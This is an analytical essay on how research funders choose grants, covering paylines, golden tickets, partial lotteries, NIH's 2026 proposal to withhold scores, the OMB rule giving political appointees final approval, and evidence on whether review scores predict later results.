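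The best-known comparison between funders, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), matched biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private philanthropy, with similar scientists on NIH grants. HHMI funds researchers for seven years, does not demand early results and gives less weight to preliminary data. According to Veugelers and colleagues, its scientists worked with more novel keywords and produced more hits than the NIH group, but also more flops, as a funder of long shots should expect.

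But it is weak evidence about peer review. HHMI may have picked bolder people, or it may have given similar people enough time and security to be bold. Only the first explanation concerns how reviewers choose. If the second is right, NIH could have encouraged bolder work by lengthening its grants, without changing its reviewers.

### Giving disagreement or one enthusiast more weight

Some reformers want funders to treat disagreement among reviewers as a point in a proposal's favour. The scientists in Carson's first experiment did so, though only slightly. They would accept an average score 0.1 points worse in exchange for an increase of 1 in the variance of the scores. Those who worked closest to a project's topic favoured disagreement most. Carson and colleagues estimated that ranking proposals this way would change about 5% of funding decisions, or 10% if the ranking used the preferences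 of the closest experts.

This tells funders what scientists want, not whether disputed projects turn out better, and only 9% of the scientists who received an invitation finished either experiment. There is also a statistical problem. Participants saw thirty scores for each project, which is enough to measure their spread fairly well. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard error of a variance estimated from n independent reviewers, as a share of the true variance, is:

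√(2 ÷ (n − 1))

If reviewers' scores are normally distributed, the standard error of the sample variance is 26% of the true variance with thirty reviewers and 100% with three. A funder that favored proposals whose scores varied widely among three reviewers would therefore mostly be rewarding chance.

A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal, even if the others score it low. Some foundations have tried this, and one reformer has proposed giving a similar power to program officers at NIH. A golden ticket can rescue a good idea whose value only one reviewer sees, but it also lets one reviewer's mistake fund a bad proposal.

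Suppose that one long shot in five is promising, with a 25% chance of producing a result worth 20, and that the rest are hopeless. Long shots chosen at random are then worth 1 on average, the same as the safe project. Two reviewers read each long shot, and each reviewer would independently champion 30% of the promising proposals and 10% of the hopeless ones.

| Rule | Promising proposals that win | Share of awards that go to promising proposals | Average value of an award |
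|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Depends on the budget | 20% | 1.0 |
| Either reviewer can fund it | 51% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Both reviewers must champion it | 9% | 69% | 3.5 |

Funding only the proposals that both reviewers champion gives better awards but misses nine in ten of the promising proposals. With these numbers, a funder should fund the few that both champion, then award the rest of its long-shot money through tickets. But if reviewers championed hopeless proposals as often as promising ones, tickets would do no better than picking proposals at random.

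There is little evidence yet on how projects funded through tickets turn out. The scientists studied by Carson and colleagues showed no preference for projects whose scores fell into two opposing groups, the kind a ticket would most often save from rejection, but the study did not test tickets directly. In 2023 Franzoni and Stephan were testing different funding rules with the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, and their results could provide better evidence. A funder that uses tickets needs especially strict conflict-of-interest rules, because a reviewer who wants to help a friend no longer has to persuade anyone.

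Another option is to give the discretion to staff. At ARPA-E, the US agency for early-stage energy technology, program directors see outside reviewers' scores but don't have to follow their ranking. Goldstein and Kearney (2017) found that the directors tended to favour proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer thought highly of them. A director can read the objections and judge whether they are fatal, which a formula based on variance can't do. But a preference for disputed proposals doesn't show that directors pick the right ones. This approach also needs staff who know the technology well, and a funder with such staff has less need for outside experts.

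Staff may also decline to use such freedom. NSF once had a scheme for small exploratory grants that program officers could award without outside review. As Veugelers and colleagues recount, Wagner and Alexander (2013) found that the officers routinely spent only a small part of the available money, even though a number of the projects had transformative results. An officer who could be blamed for a failed award may be as cautious as a review panel. A funder that wants its staff to take risks has to judge them on a whole set of awards and expect most of those awards to fail.

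### Separate schemes and longer grants

Many funders set aside money for high-risk research, so that risky proposals compete with each other rather than with safe ones. The amounts are often small. Azoulay and Greenblatt report that NIH made 106 awards under its special high-risk schemes in 2021, equal to 1.4% of its standard research grants by number and 1.8% by value.

A separate budget doesn't help much if reviewers judge proposals the way they usually do. The ERC's mission was high-risk research, yet its panels still seem to have penalised novel records. Veugelers and colleagues cite similar findings from France and Switzerland, where researchers with a history of novel work were more likely to apply to schemes for new or breakthrough research. In France they were no more likely than others to win, and in Switzerland they were less likely. Such schemes also give applicants a reason to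 describe ordinary projects as daring. Funders therefore need to give reviewers different instructions as well as set aside a separate budget. Reviewers could estimate how much the result would be worth if the project worked, and separately judge whether its chance of working is above some low minimum, such as the 5% at which the long shot in the earlier example breaks even.

Funding people for longer, as HHMI does, gives them time to recover from a failure. The ERC's grants last five years and can reach €2.5 million, yet Veugelers and colleagues found no general increase in highly novel papers among the winners. Early-career winners did become more likely to publish such papers relative to applicants rejected at the second stage. But much of that difference arose because the rejected applicants cut back on novel work, perhaps having concluded that it would not be rewarded. Competition for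 long grants may therefore discourage risky work among unsuccessful applicants, even if the grants protect the people who win them.

Choosing people over projects also puts young researchers at a disadvantage. Trattner and LaRosa discuss a recent proposal by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon to base funding more on researchers, their teams and their previous work, with protections such as ring-fenced money. They consider it a sensible response to applications that are increasingly easy to optimise, but ask how a researcher is supposed to build the necessary record. Young applicants have had the least chance to show that their unusual ideas work, so a panel that judges records would have the least evidence about them.

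### Paying for the uncertain part first

Trattner and LaRosa propose a limited preparation grant, which a funder would judge by how much uncertainty it resolves. The researcher studying the small language could spend a year finding out whether a usable dataset and a willing news organisation exist. If they don't, the grant has still been useful, because the funder has avoided paying for the full project.

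Pilot studies could let a funder try more long shots like the earlier one, each with a 10% chance of success. Suppose a pilot costs a tenth of a full grant and identifies half of the projects that will fail, without stopping any that would succeed. Of every 100 long shots, 45 end after the pilot and 55 go on to a full grant. The average cost per project falls to 0.1 + 0.55 = 0.65 of a full grant, so a budget of 20 grants covers about 31 long shots instead of 20. The expected number of successes rises from 2 to about 3.1, and the chance of at least one rises from 88% to 96%.

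The saving depends on how much the funder can learn from a cheap pilot. Some projects, such as a large clinical trial, may give no clear answer until most of the money is spent. The funder also has to let researchers report a failed pilot without harming their next application. Otherwise, they will propose pilots that they already know will work.

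## Turning scores into awards

Once the reviews are in, a funder has to use imprecise scores to decide which applications to fund. Suppose it can afford 13 of every 100. It could fund the 13 with the best scores. It could let staff choose, either from a broad band of top-scoring applications or from the whole list. It could draw lots among applications that reviewers couldn't rank one above another. Or it could send the choices to political appointees, who may refuse any of them.

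| Method | Who ends up deciding | Error it invites | How an outsider could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict payline | Reviewers, and luck near the line | Treating a tiny difference in scores as real | Compare later results just above and just below the line |
| Broad bands | Staff, within each band | Ignoring large differences inside a band | Obtain the underlying scores and compare winners with losers |
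| Partial lottery | Reviewers choose the entrants, then chance decides | Letting in too many entrants, so that strong proposals lose to weak ones | Check the draw against a list of entrants fixed beforehand |
| Staff discretion | Program officers and their directors | Favouritism or excessive caution | Read the recorded reasons for awards made out of score order |
| Approval by appointees | Appointees, who can overrule reviewers and staff | Refusing good science because of its topic or its author | Compare refusals by topic and institution, if the agency records them |

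Funders often combine these methods. An NIH institute might fund nearly every application above a payline and let its staff pick a few from below it.

### Strict paylines

A payline decides most awards in advance. Lower percentiles are better at NIH, so an institute with a payline of 10 normally funds every application from the 1st percentile to the 10th. This leaves officials little room to help a friend or punish a critic. Exceptions are easy to spot, because an applicant at the 6th percentile who gets no money knows that the institute made one.

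The trouble is that the line separates applications that reviewers can't tell apart. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the better-scoring of two applications really is better is:

P = Φ(d × √(R ÷ (2(1 − R))))

Here d is the gap between the two scores in standard deviations, R is the reliability of the scores, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. "Better" means only that the whole pool of possible reviewers would prefer that application on average. The 10th and 11th percentiles are 0.055 standard deviations apart. With a reliability of 0.61, the figure for three reviewers in the random sample of NIH applications, P is 52%. An institute with a payline of 10 funds the application at the 10th percentile and rejects the one at the 11th, but it is only slightly more likely than not to have funded the better one.

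NIH's scoring scale may add to the problem. Reviewers used a 40-point scale until 2009, when NIH replaced it with the current 9-point scale. Nakamura, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *Testing of 2 Application Ranking Approaches*, describe concerns that reviewers have only about half of the new scale, and so few scores, to rank the competitive half of applications. A finer scale would break some ties without resolving disagreements among reviewers.

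A strict payline also leaves staff no chance to correct for a panel's conservatism or to turn down a near-duplicate of another funded project.

These problems get worse as money gets tighter. In *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, DrugMonkey (2026), a pseudonymous scientist who reviews for NIH, reports that NIH had funded nearly every application at about the 9th percentile or better, but in the 2025 fiscal year that cutoff moved to about the 4th. Many applications with single-digit percentiles got nothing, and the overall success rate fell from about 20% to about 13%. DrugMonkey blames these changes largely on a policy of paying for several years of a grant at once.

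### NIH moves away from paylines

In November 2025 NIH announced its Unified Funding Strategy, which tells institutes to stop relying on paylines and instead weigh the reviews together with their own priorities, strategic plans and budgets. NIH argues that paylines overemphasize numerical scores. It says institutes should still put scientific merit first and consider all the information from peer review.

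That same month NIH also cut the share of applications that most panels discuss from about half to 30% to 35%, because the autumn shutdown had cancelled so many meetings. Panels vote to label the middle third "competitive but not discussed" and the bottom third "not competitive and not discussed". NIH explains in *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026) that applications in the middle third get three written critiques but no overall score, and that program staff may still recommend them for funding. An application near the 60th percentile, which would not have been discussed even in a normal year, can therefore win a grant.

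NIH introduced this as a temporary measure but has kept extending it. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), issued in September, applied it to applications going to the institutes' advisory councils in January 2027. NIH already had more than 35,000 of these before the small-business applications arrived, and the previous record for one round was 33,640. The rule began because of the shutdown, but NIH now seems to be keeping it because of the number of applications.

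In August 2026 NIH proposed a larger change. Panel members would score applications as they do now, and NIH would still calculate the final overall impact score, but only to assign each application one of three labels. The top 25% would be "most competitive", the next 25% would be "competitive", and the rest would be "not discussed". NIH would withhold the score and the percentile from applicants, their institutions, program staff, institute leaders and advisory councils. They would still see the label, the critiques, the assigned reviewers' scores on separate criteria and, for discussed applications, a summary of the discussion.

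A working group of NIH leaders recommended this after looking at NIH's data, other funders' practices and research on whether scores predict results. NIH says that scores are estimates that can't separate applications precisely, and that the critiques contain information a single number leaves out. It expects program staff who don't see the number to rely more on their own expertise and on what the institute already funds. NIH adds in *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) that it made the bands wide enough not to act as new paylines, and that the change would bring it closer to NSF and the departments of energy and agriculture. The similarity to NSF is limited, because an NSF program officer can depart from the reviewers' ratings but still sees them.

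### The 3rd and 24th percentiles

The evidence on reliability supports NIH's view that scores are imprecise. Imprecision is a reason to ignore small differences in scores, but the proposal would also hide large ones.

Suppose two applications on kidney disease reach the same institute, one at the 3rd percentile and the other at the 24th. Both would be "most competitive", and the program officer choosing between them would not know which had scored better. Their scores are about 1.17 standard deviations apart. With a reliability of 0.61, the formula gives an 85% chance that the first is better. With a reliability of only 0.2, which Forscher and colleagues estimated for three reviewers of applications that were already good, the chance is still 66%. Meanwhile, applications at the 25th and 26th percentiles would get different labels, although the chance that the first is better is only 51%.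 (The final score averages a whole panel, whose members also influence one another, so a reliability based on three independent reviewers is only a rough guide.)

The program officer would still have the three critiques, with scores for importance and rigor that anyone can average, but not the votes of the rest of the panel. Suppose the assigned reviewers liked both kidney projects equally, but another member pointed out that the patient registry the second one depends on had closed. The rest of the panel then gave it poor scores, and it dropped to the 24th percentile. Only the final score would show how seriously the panel took the problem. The American Institute of Biological Sciences made this objection in comments to NIH, noting that the score is the only result of the review that reflects how every member voted after the discussion (AIBS 2026). The point is correct, though AIBS also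 sells peer review services to funders and so has some stake in how much panels matter.

A good account of the discussion would mention the registry. Under the temporary rules, however, NIH has replaced the summaries' narrative paragraphs about the discussion with one sentence on how far the panel agreed and a list of the main points that drove the score. NIH could restore the full summaries before asking staff to rely on them. Otherwise, staff would be relying on accounts that NIH had recently made much shorter.

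Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, expects program officers to rebuild the ranking themselves, as undocumented "shadow rankings" drawn from the critiques. These would probably be less reliable than the panel's score, and each officer might compile them differently. Marcum also points out that the "competitive" band would include both applications that narrowly missed funding and ones that need a complete redesign, so a young researcher could not tell whether to resubmit or start again.

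The Society for Neuroscience (2026) accepts that scores may not distinguish between closely ranked applications and should not settle awards alone. It mainly worries that review would become an "eligibility screen", with administrators choosing among the applications that passed. It also argues that applicants, Congress and the public would find it harder to tell when NIH had departed from the panel's judgment. At present, if an institute funds an application at the 24th percentile over one at the 3rd, anyone with the scores can ask why. The institute may have a good reason, such as a shortage of research on a neglected disease.

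NIH could preserve some of this accountability, because it would still hold the scores. If staff ignored quality within the top band, the applications they funded from it would have an average percentile of about 13. In a sample of 100 awards, the standard error would be about 0.7, so an average of 8 would be clear evidence that staff were recovering much of the panel's ranking from the critiques. An inspector general could check this every year without telling program officers any scores. NIH doesn't mention such an audit in its notice.

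DrugMonkey suspects that NIH already chooses this way. The reviewer looked up which applications from one recent panel had won money and found few awards, although many applications had seemed to score in the single digits. Some awards had gone to applications that could not have scored especially well. This is one person's recollection of one panel, and the reviewer doesn't know the final percentiles. DrugMonkey also points out that reviewers who believe their scores no longer matter may start writing critiques to please program staff, praising whatever the agency's leaders currently favour. An audit of scores would miss this. DrugMonkey admits that nearly all reviewers already shade their scores toward the decision they want. If they did the same with the critiques, program officers would have less reason to trust the text that NIH wants them to rely on.

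AIBS asked NIH to withdraw the proposal or, failing that, to keep showing scores to staff and councils and to run a pilot first. In a simple pilot, NIH could hide the scores from a random half of its program officers for a year and compare the awards that the two groups recommend. The agency took comments until 13 October 2026 and described the exercise in its notice as for planning only.

### Drawing lots where scores run out

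In *ORFG Responds to NIH RFI on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes*, the Open Research Funders Group suggested that NIH report how uncertain each score is and experiment with partial lotteries. A funder that knows how uncertain the scores are can tell which applications belong in the lottery.

How much a lottery lowers the quality of awards, as reviewers judge it, depends almost entirely on how many applications enter it. Suppose again that a funder can make 13 awards per 100 applications and that scores follow a bell curve. If it funds the 13 applications with the best scores, its awards will be better, in the reviewers' collective opinion, than 13 picked at random from all 100. The table shows what percentage of that improvement remains under other rules.

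| How the funder picks 13 of 100 | Share of the improvement that remains |
|---|---|
| The 13 best scores | 100% |
| The 8 best, then 5 by lot from the next 10 | 97% |
| All 13 by lot from the best 25 | 78% |
| All 13 by lot from the best 67 | 33% |

The percentages don't depend on how reliable the scores are, because noise reduces all these improvements in the same proportion. A lottery among the applications nearest the line would lose almost none of the improvement. Choosing at random within NIH's proposed top band would lose 22% of it, and program officers would have to make up that loss by reading critiques and balancing the institute's portfolio.

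To limit the number of proposals in its lottery, the Swiss National Science Foundation uses a statistical method that Heyard and colleagues described in 2022. The model treats each score as a mixture of the proposal's quality, the assessor's strictness and random error. It is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each proposal's quality, with a probability for each, rather than a single estimate. A computer draws a plausible quality for every proposal, ranks them all, and repeats this thousands of times. A proposal's average position is its expected rank, and the spread of its positions shows how uncertain that rank is.

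Suppose a funder can support 30 proposals. A proposal with an expected rank of 20 and a plausible range of 13 to 26 is funded without a lottery. One with an expected rank of 55 and a range of 45 to 64 is rejected. A third, with an expected rank of 33 and a range of 24 to 41, could fall on either side of the cutoff, so it enters the lottery. The number of proposals in the lottery therefore depends on how much the assessors disagreed. But the model can only estimate random disagreement. If all the assessors undervalue a proposal for the same reason, it will get a poor rank with a narrow range and never reach the lottery.

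Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a wider lottery to allocate its Explorer Grants, which are small awards for potentially transformative research. Assessors who don't know the applicants' names decide only whether each proposal is viable and could be transformative, and every proposal that passes enters the draw. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants, but only 126 people, 39% of those invited, replied, so the results are at best a rough guide to applicants' opinions. Of those who replied, 63% found a lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% did not, while only 40% favoured lotteries for other kinds of grant. Past winners supported lotteries more than losers did, and most respondents said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on the application.

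The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a trial in 2022 that awards small research grants by lottery among proposals of sufficient quality. It later reported that awards were going to a wider range of institutions and to more researchers from ethnic minorities. This could be because a random draw is unbiased or because the lottery attracted different applicants. To separate these explanations, one would compare the winners with the proposals that entered the draw, and the proposals in the draw with all those submitted.

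A draw among all acceptable proposals discards much of what reviewers know, by the arithmetic above. That may be reasonable for small grants, where detailed ranking could take more of reviewers' time than it is worth, but it makes less sense for a five-year laboratory grant. Applicants may also find it hard to accept a random decision after years of preparation, though a payline can be nearly as random without anyone saying so. And a lottery doesn't remove bias from the choice of who enters.

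Only a lottery lets a funder learn what its money achieved by comparing the later careers of applicants who won and lost the draw, because chance alone separates the two groups.

### The proposed federal grants rule

A much larger change to American grant-making would give political appointees the final decision on awards. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed it in May 2026 together with 41 agencies that make grants. Under OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), each agency head would name one or more senior appointees to review every discretionary award, meaning any award the law does not require the agency to make. The appointees or their designees would check that each award fits the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest. Awards would have to advance the president's policy priorities where applicable. They could not support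 racial preferences, denial of "the sex binary in humans", illegal immigration, or anything that promotes "anti-American values".

The rule would let agencies keep their review panels, but only as advisers. Appointees would have to use their own judgment and could not "routinely defer" to anyone else's recommendation. The rule would carry out an August 2025 executive order that already called for reviews by appointees.

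Some of the other principles resemble what reformers of peer review want. Under these, agencies should fund a mix of projects with quick results and projects that might lead to breakthroughs later, and should care more about an institution's rigour than its prestige. Appointees could in theory use these principles to fund a risky project that a cautious panel would turn down. But the proposed text is much more specific about what appointees must refuse than about how to recognise a breakthrough.

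OMB argues that public money should serve purposes the public has chosen. It says that agencies wasted grants on political causes between 2021 and 2024, and that only closer oversight can prevent a repeat. Its main example from science is a 2024 Senate committee report on NSF. The committee classed more than a tenth of a sample of over 3,000 grants, worth over $2 billion, as promoting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or neo-Marxist ideas. By its count, such projects rose from 0.29% of new NSF grants in 2021 to 27% in 2024.

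One serious argument doesn't depend on those figures. Voters can remove a president, but they can't remove the members of a study section. Scientists know more than officials about whether an experiment will work, but they have no special authority over whether the country should spend more on Alzheimer's disease or on malaria. Hardwig accepted that a layperson may stop deferring to experts who have a stake in the answer, and researchers have an obvious stake in how much money their own field gets.

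The NSF figures are weaker support than they seem. They depend on what the committee counted, and even by its own count, a rise from almost nothing to 27% in three years is too fast to be explained by reviewers gradually changing their minds. More likely, the agency's leaders changed what they asked for, or applicants changed how they described their work to suit those leaders. Either way, elected governments already had a strong influence on NSF grants. An administration that wants different research can publicly change the calls for proposals, the budgets and the review criteria, and leave panels to decide which proposals would best carry out that research.

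Appointees who review awards one at a time can refuse a project for not serving the national interest, but they can also refuse it because of who proposed it or because its results might embarrass someone. *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* (Vergano, 2026) quotes an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists who fears that politically connected industries could block research into the risks of their products. It also reports experts' doubts that appointees could judge the science.

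The workload adds to those doubts. If an agency made 10,000 awards a year and an appointee spent half an hour on each, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, which is full-time work for about two and a half people. Half an hour is long enough to search a proposal for forbidden topics, but not to form an independent opinion of its methods. Appointees would therefore check most proposals for policy compliance, or pass the reviews to designees, who might be the same staff who recommended the award.

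The argument for democratic control also supports control by Congress, which created these programmes and votes the money for them. In *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), AIBS urges its members to write to their representatives about the rule, which it argues would shift control over spending from Congress to the executive branch. AIBS also objects that agencies could end a grant when their priorities change. NSF's grant conditions have already allowed this since at least November 2020, according to *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026), a legal briefing by CRS, Congress's research service.

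CRS raises a separate doubt about whether OMB has the legal authority to bind universities directly. OMB now issues guidance, which each agency is supposed to adopt through its own rules. Under the proposal, OMB's future changes would bind agencies and universities without that step. OMB relies mainly on a 1990 law that lets it set "financial management policies and requirements" for the executive branch. The law doesn't expressly let OMB bind anyone outside government, and CRS found no court decision on the question.

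### Congress's block and the Justice Department

Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reports that OMB received almost half a million responses to the proposal and that opponents threatened to sue. More than 100 House Democrats called the proposal "disastrous and likely unlawful", according to the law firm Brownstein's *“Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance” Proposed Rule Summary* (2026). Kovac's *U.S. lawmakers push to put controversial OMB research grant rules on hold* described significant bipartisan pushback in August.

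OMB had wanted the rule in force by 1 October 2026, but Section 157 of the temporary spending law that President Trump signed on 2 September forbids it to finalise this rule, or one substantially like it, through 11 December. The electricity trade group APPA reported that the law passed the House by 370 votes to 48 and the Senate by 90 to 6. Those votes are weak evidence of what members thought about the grants rule, because the same law kept the whole government funded.

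OMB may finalise the rule after 11 December unless Congress renews the ban. An undated appeal to scientists, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warns that none of the proposed funding bills includes the ban. Passing one of them unchanged would therefore let it lapse.

The ban also does not stop agencies from writing parts of the proposal into their own policies. AIBS reported in November that several were doing so, and it wants Congress to say explicitly that the ban covers those policies. After reading thousands of comments on its draft rulebook, NSF instead removed the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal.

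The Justice Department has meanwhile decided to stop using outside reviewers, several sources told CBS News in August 2026. *DOJ to stop using outside experts to help vet competitive grant applicants* reports that the department's Office of Justice Programs had used them for decades to help choose among police forces, victims' services and criminal justice researchers. The department awards billions of dollars in grants each year. Without outside reviewers, an outsider who suspected favouritism would have no independent scores to compare with the awards. OMB's rule would at least let agencies keep that check by retaining peer review as advice.

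## Checking whether the reviewers were right

When staff, appointees or a lottery depart from a panel's ranking, how much the funder loses depends on whether the ranking predicted anything. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a novice can have about an expert. A funder would have to build one for its reviewers by comparing their scores with what the projects later achieved, and it can rarely do that properly.

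The funder has little evidence about the projects it rejected, and it has to wait years for results from the ones it supported. The largest study of NIH's scores came out in 2015 and included no grants newer than 2008. By 2015, NIH had replaced the scoring scale and cut applications from 25 pages to 12.

Funding also changes the results. A laboratory with a grant can hire people and buy equipment, so it will probably publish more than one without, even if the funder chose the winners at random. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* pooled studies of medical grant competitions and found that winners published an average of 17.6 papers in the four or five years after the award, compared with 12.9 for rejected applicants. But winners had also published more over a similar period before the award, 15.0 papers to 11.3, so 3.7 papers of the later 4.7-paper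 gap already existed. The increase of one paper could come from the grants, the reviewers' foresight or both.

Researchers mostly measure the value of funded work by counting citations. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, explain why this is a poor measure. Scientists choose references partly to persuade readers, and they cite striking results much more often than equally relevant studies that found little or nothing. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations have turned out to be wrong. Lindner and Nakamura worked for the NIH centre that runs the review panels, so they had a stake in how people judged the panels' scores, but other researchers had already documented these faults in citation counts.

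Judging reviewers by results would be unfair to some of them, even if results could be measured perfectly. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a promising vaccine that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects. A reviewer who supported it may have judged the proposal correctly. Similarly, if a reviewer supports only projects with a 10% chance of success and is right about those odds, about nine in ten will still fail.

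### Scores and results among funded grants

In their 2015 study, Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined 137,215 R01 grants that NIH had funded since 1980. They compared each grant's percentile from peer review with the number of papers that acknowledged the grant within five years, citations to those papers through 2013, and related patents. Every project in the sample had been funded, so the results could not be due to some projects having a grant and others not.

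Li and Agha tested whether panels had learned anything from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV, by controlling for more and more information about the applicants. The table shows how much less a grant produced when its score was one standard deviation (about 10 percentile points) worse.

| Held constant | Fewer publications | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% | 18.6% |
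| Panel, year and NIH institute | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also the applicant's past papers and citations | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also degrees, experience, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | 7.3% | 14.8% |

Past publications account for some of the link, but the other facts about the applicant make almost no difference to it. The scores were better at predicting big successes than ordinary ones. With everything in the last row held constant, a score one standard deviation worse went with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%, compared with 16% fewer among the top 5%. This is evidence against the idea that panels systematically mark down the most important work, although Li and Agha could not see what the rejected applicants would have done. The scores and the citations may also have the same biases, as in Li's study of close reviewers.

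A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and drew a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because NIH seldom set its paylines at a worse score than that. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity, and the more productive of two grants had the better score about 54% of the time. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better did earn significantly more citations than the rest, but 334 of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score (percentile zero) produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers should only identify the top 20% of applications, and that the agency should then choose among them at random or by its own priorities.

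### Why both findings can hold

A score can separate good applications from poor ones and still be nearly useless for choosing among the best. Suppose that, across all applications, scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the eventual value of the research, and that both follow bell curves. For two applications whose scores are z₁ and z₂ standard deviations above average, the chance that the better-scoring one turns out more valuable is:

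P = Φ(0.3 × (z₁ − z₂) ÷ √(2 × (1 − 0.3²)))

| Percentiles compared | Chance that the better score goes with the more valuable project |
|---|---|
| 5th and 95th | 77% |
| 5th and 50th | 64% |
| 5th and 15th | 55% |
| 10th and 11th | just over 50% |

In the top fifth alone, the correlation falls from 0.3 to about 0.15. This is the same restriction of range that lowered measured agreement among reviewers of funded applications. Lindner and Nakamura describe a real example from a test for trainee pilots. Test scores correlated at 0.64 with completing the training across all candidates, but at only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores. A flying school that admitted only that 13% could easily have decided that its test barely predicted who would finish.

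But this does not explain most of the disagreement about NIH, because three-quarters of Li and Agha's grants were also at the 20th percentile or better. The two teams disagree mainly because they asked different questions. Li and Agha estimated how much results differ by score on average, while Fang and colleagues asked how well a score predicts a single grant's results.

The same figures can make review scores look like weak predictors or useful ones. In Fang and colleagues' sample, each percentile point worse went with 9.6 fewer citations, so grants ten points apart differed by 96 citations on average. Citations per grant had a standard deviation of 574 in the full data. Given that spread, if two grants were ten points apart, the better-scoring one would have more citations only about 55% of the time. This estimate is rough because it assumes that citations follow a bell curve, which they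 do not. But suppose the grants are spread evenly over the top 20 percentiles and the agency can fund half of them. Choosing the better-scoring half rather than a random half would add about 48 citations per grant, or a sixth of the overall average of 291. Most agencies would welcome a gain of that size if citations measured what they valued.

*Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015), a study of grants from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, likewise says the studies conflict because they addressed different questions and measured different outcomes. It found that grants with better percentiles had larger budgets, and that percentile was not associated with the number of highly cited papers per million dollars. Li and Agha's main comparisons did not adjust for grant size, so larger budgets may explain some of the link they found.

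This research therefore supports NIH's case for ignoring small differences in score, but not for withholding large ones from its staff.

### Projects that missed the cut

All these studies leave out projects that scored too badly to win money. Congress unintentionally made it possible to study some of them in 2009, when its economic stimulus package gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. NIH used part of the money to fund applications that reviewers had liked but that had fallen below the payline. Park, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Project selection in NIH*, compared these projects with ones that had won regular funding under the same calls. The detailed figures here come from their 2014 manuscript.

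The 2,790 stimulus projects did somewhat worse than the 9,866 regular ones. Their most-cited papers received 9.9% fewer citations, or 13.8% fewer per dollar, and the projects were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5%. They were no more likely to end without a publication. Stimulus projects generally started later, which could have hurt their results, but the gap remained when Park and colleagues compared only projects that began in the same few months.

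The gap nearly disappeared once they adjusted for features of the projects and teams, which they took as a sign that NIH might be using those features as cues to quality. But the strongest of these features was team size, which they measured by counting the different authors on a project's papers. A project that publishes more will usually have more authors for that reason alone, so adjusting for team size removes part of the difference in output that the study set out to measure. The unadjusted gap is probably the better guide.

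A smaller comparison at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar between 165 stimulus grants and 458 regular ones. It was too small to contradict Park and colleagues. If its results varied as much as citations did in Li and Agha's data, a study of that size would detect a true gap of 14% only about one time in eight.

NIH staff also fund some badly scored applications in ordinary years. In Li and Agha's data, about 1% of grants had percentiles worse than 50, and these received more citations than their scores would suggest. Program officers may have spotted merits that the panels missed. They may also have fixed the problems, since institutes negotiate changes before making an award, as Lindner and Nakamura point out. Budgets and durations shrank most for the applications with the worst scores, so the projects carried out often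 differed from the ones the panels had scored.

### Following what reviewers rejected

A funder can also follow unsuccessful applicants. *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* did this for two European Molecular Biology Organization schemes for young scientists. Successful applicants went on to publish more papers than rejected ones, but their papers were not consistently cited more often. The study found no clear evidence that the committee had picked the best people.

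Rejected work is easier to track at academic conferences, because authors usually publish it elsewhere. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang imagined that the organisers had accepted 10% more papers, and used later citations to compare different ways of choosing the extra ones.

Choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores beat a random draw by 6.6 points on a 0-to-100 citation ranking. Favouring papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than the draw. This is the first direct test of the reasoning behind golden tickets, and it counts against that reasoning but isn't conclusive. A reviewer with only one ticket might use it based on knowledge that the scores don't show. Wang also measured average citations, whereas supporters of tickets hope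 for a few extraordinary results. And judging a finished paper involves much less guesswork than judging a proposal.

Wang could find no citation record for nearly a third of the rejected papers. Missing results like these can make a success rate very uncertain. If a funder traces 70% of its rejected projects and finds that 40% of those succeeded, the true rate for all its rejected projects could be anywhere from 28%, if every untraced project failed, to 58%, if every one succeeded. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) found that tracing worked better for some groups of authors than for others, and that rejected papers from less prestigious groups ended up in lower-ranked venues than the extent of their revisions would predict. A funder that judged these papers by where they were published would mistake that disadvantage for a lack of merit.

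### Looking for a better measure of success

In June 2026 NIH asked the public for help measuring scientific impact. Its *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026) acknowledges that current measures rely heavily on publication and citation counts for individual scientists. NIH asked for specific indicators of rigour and replication, data sharing, mentoring, teamwork, commercial use and benefit to the public. It also asked about basic research with a high risk of failure, which would score poorly on most of those indicators. The comment period closed in August.

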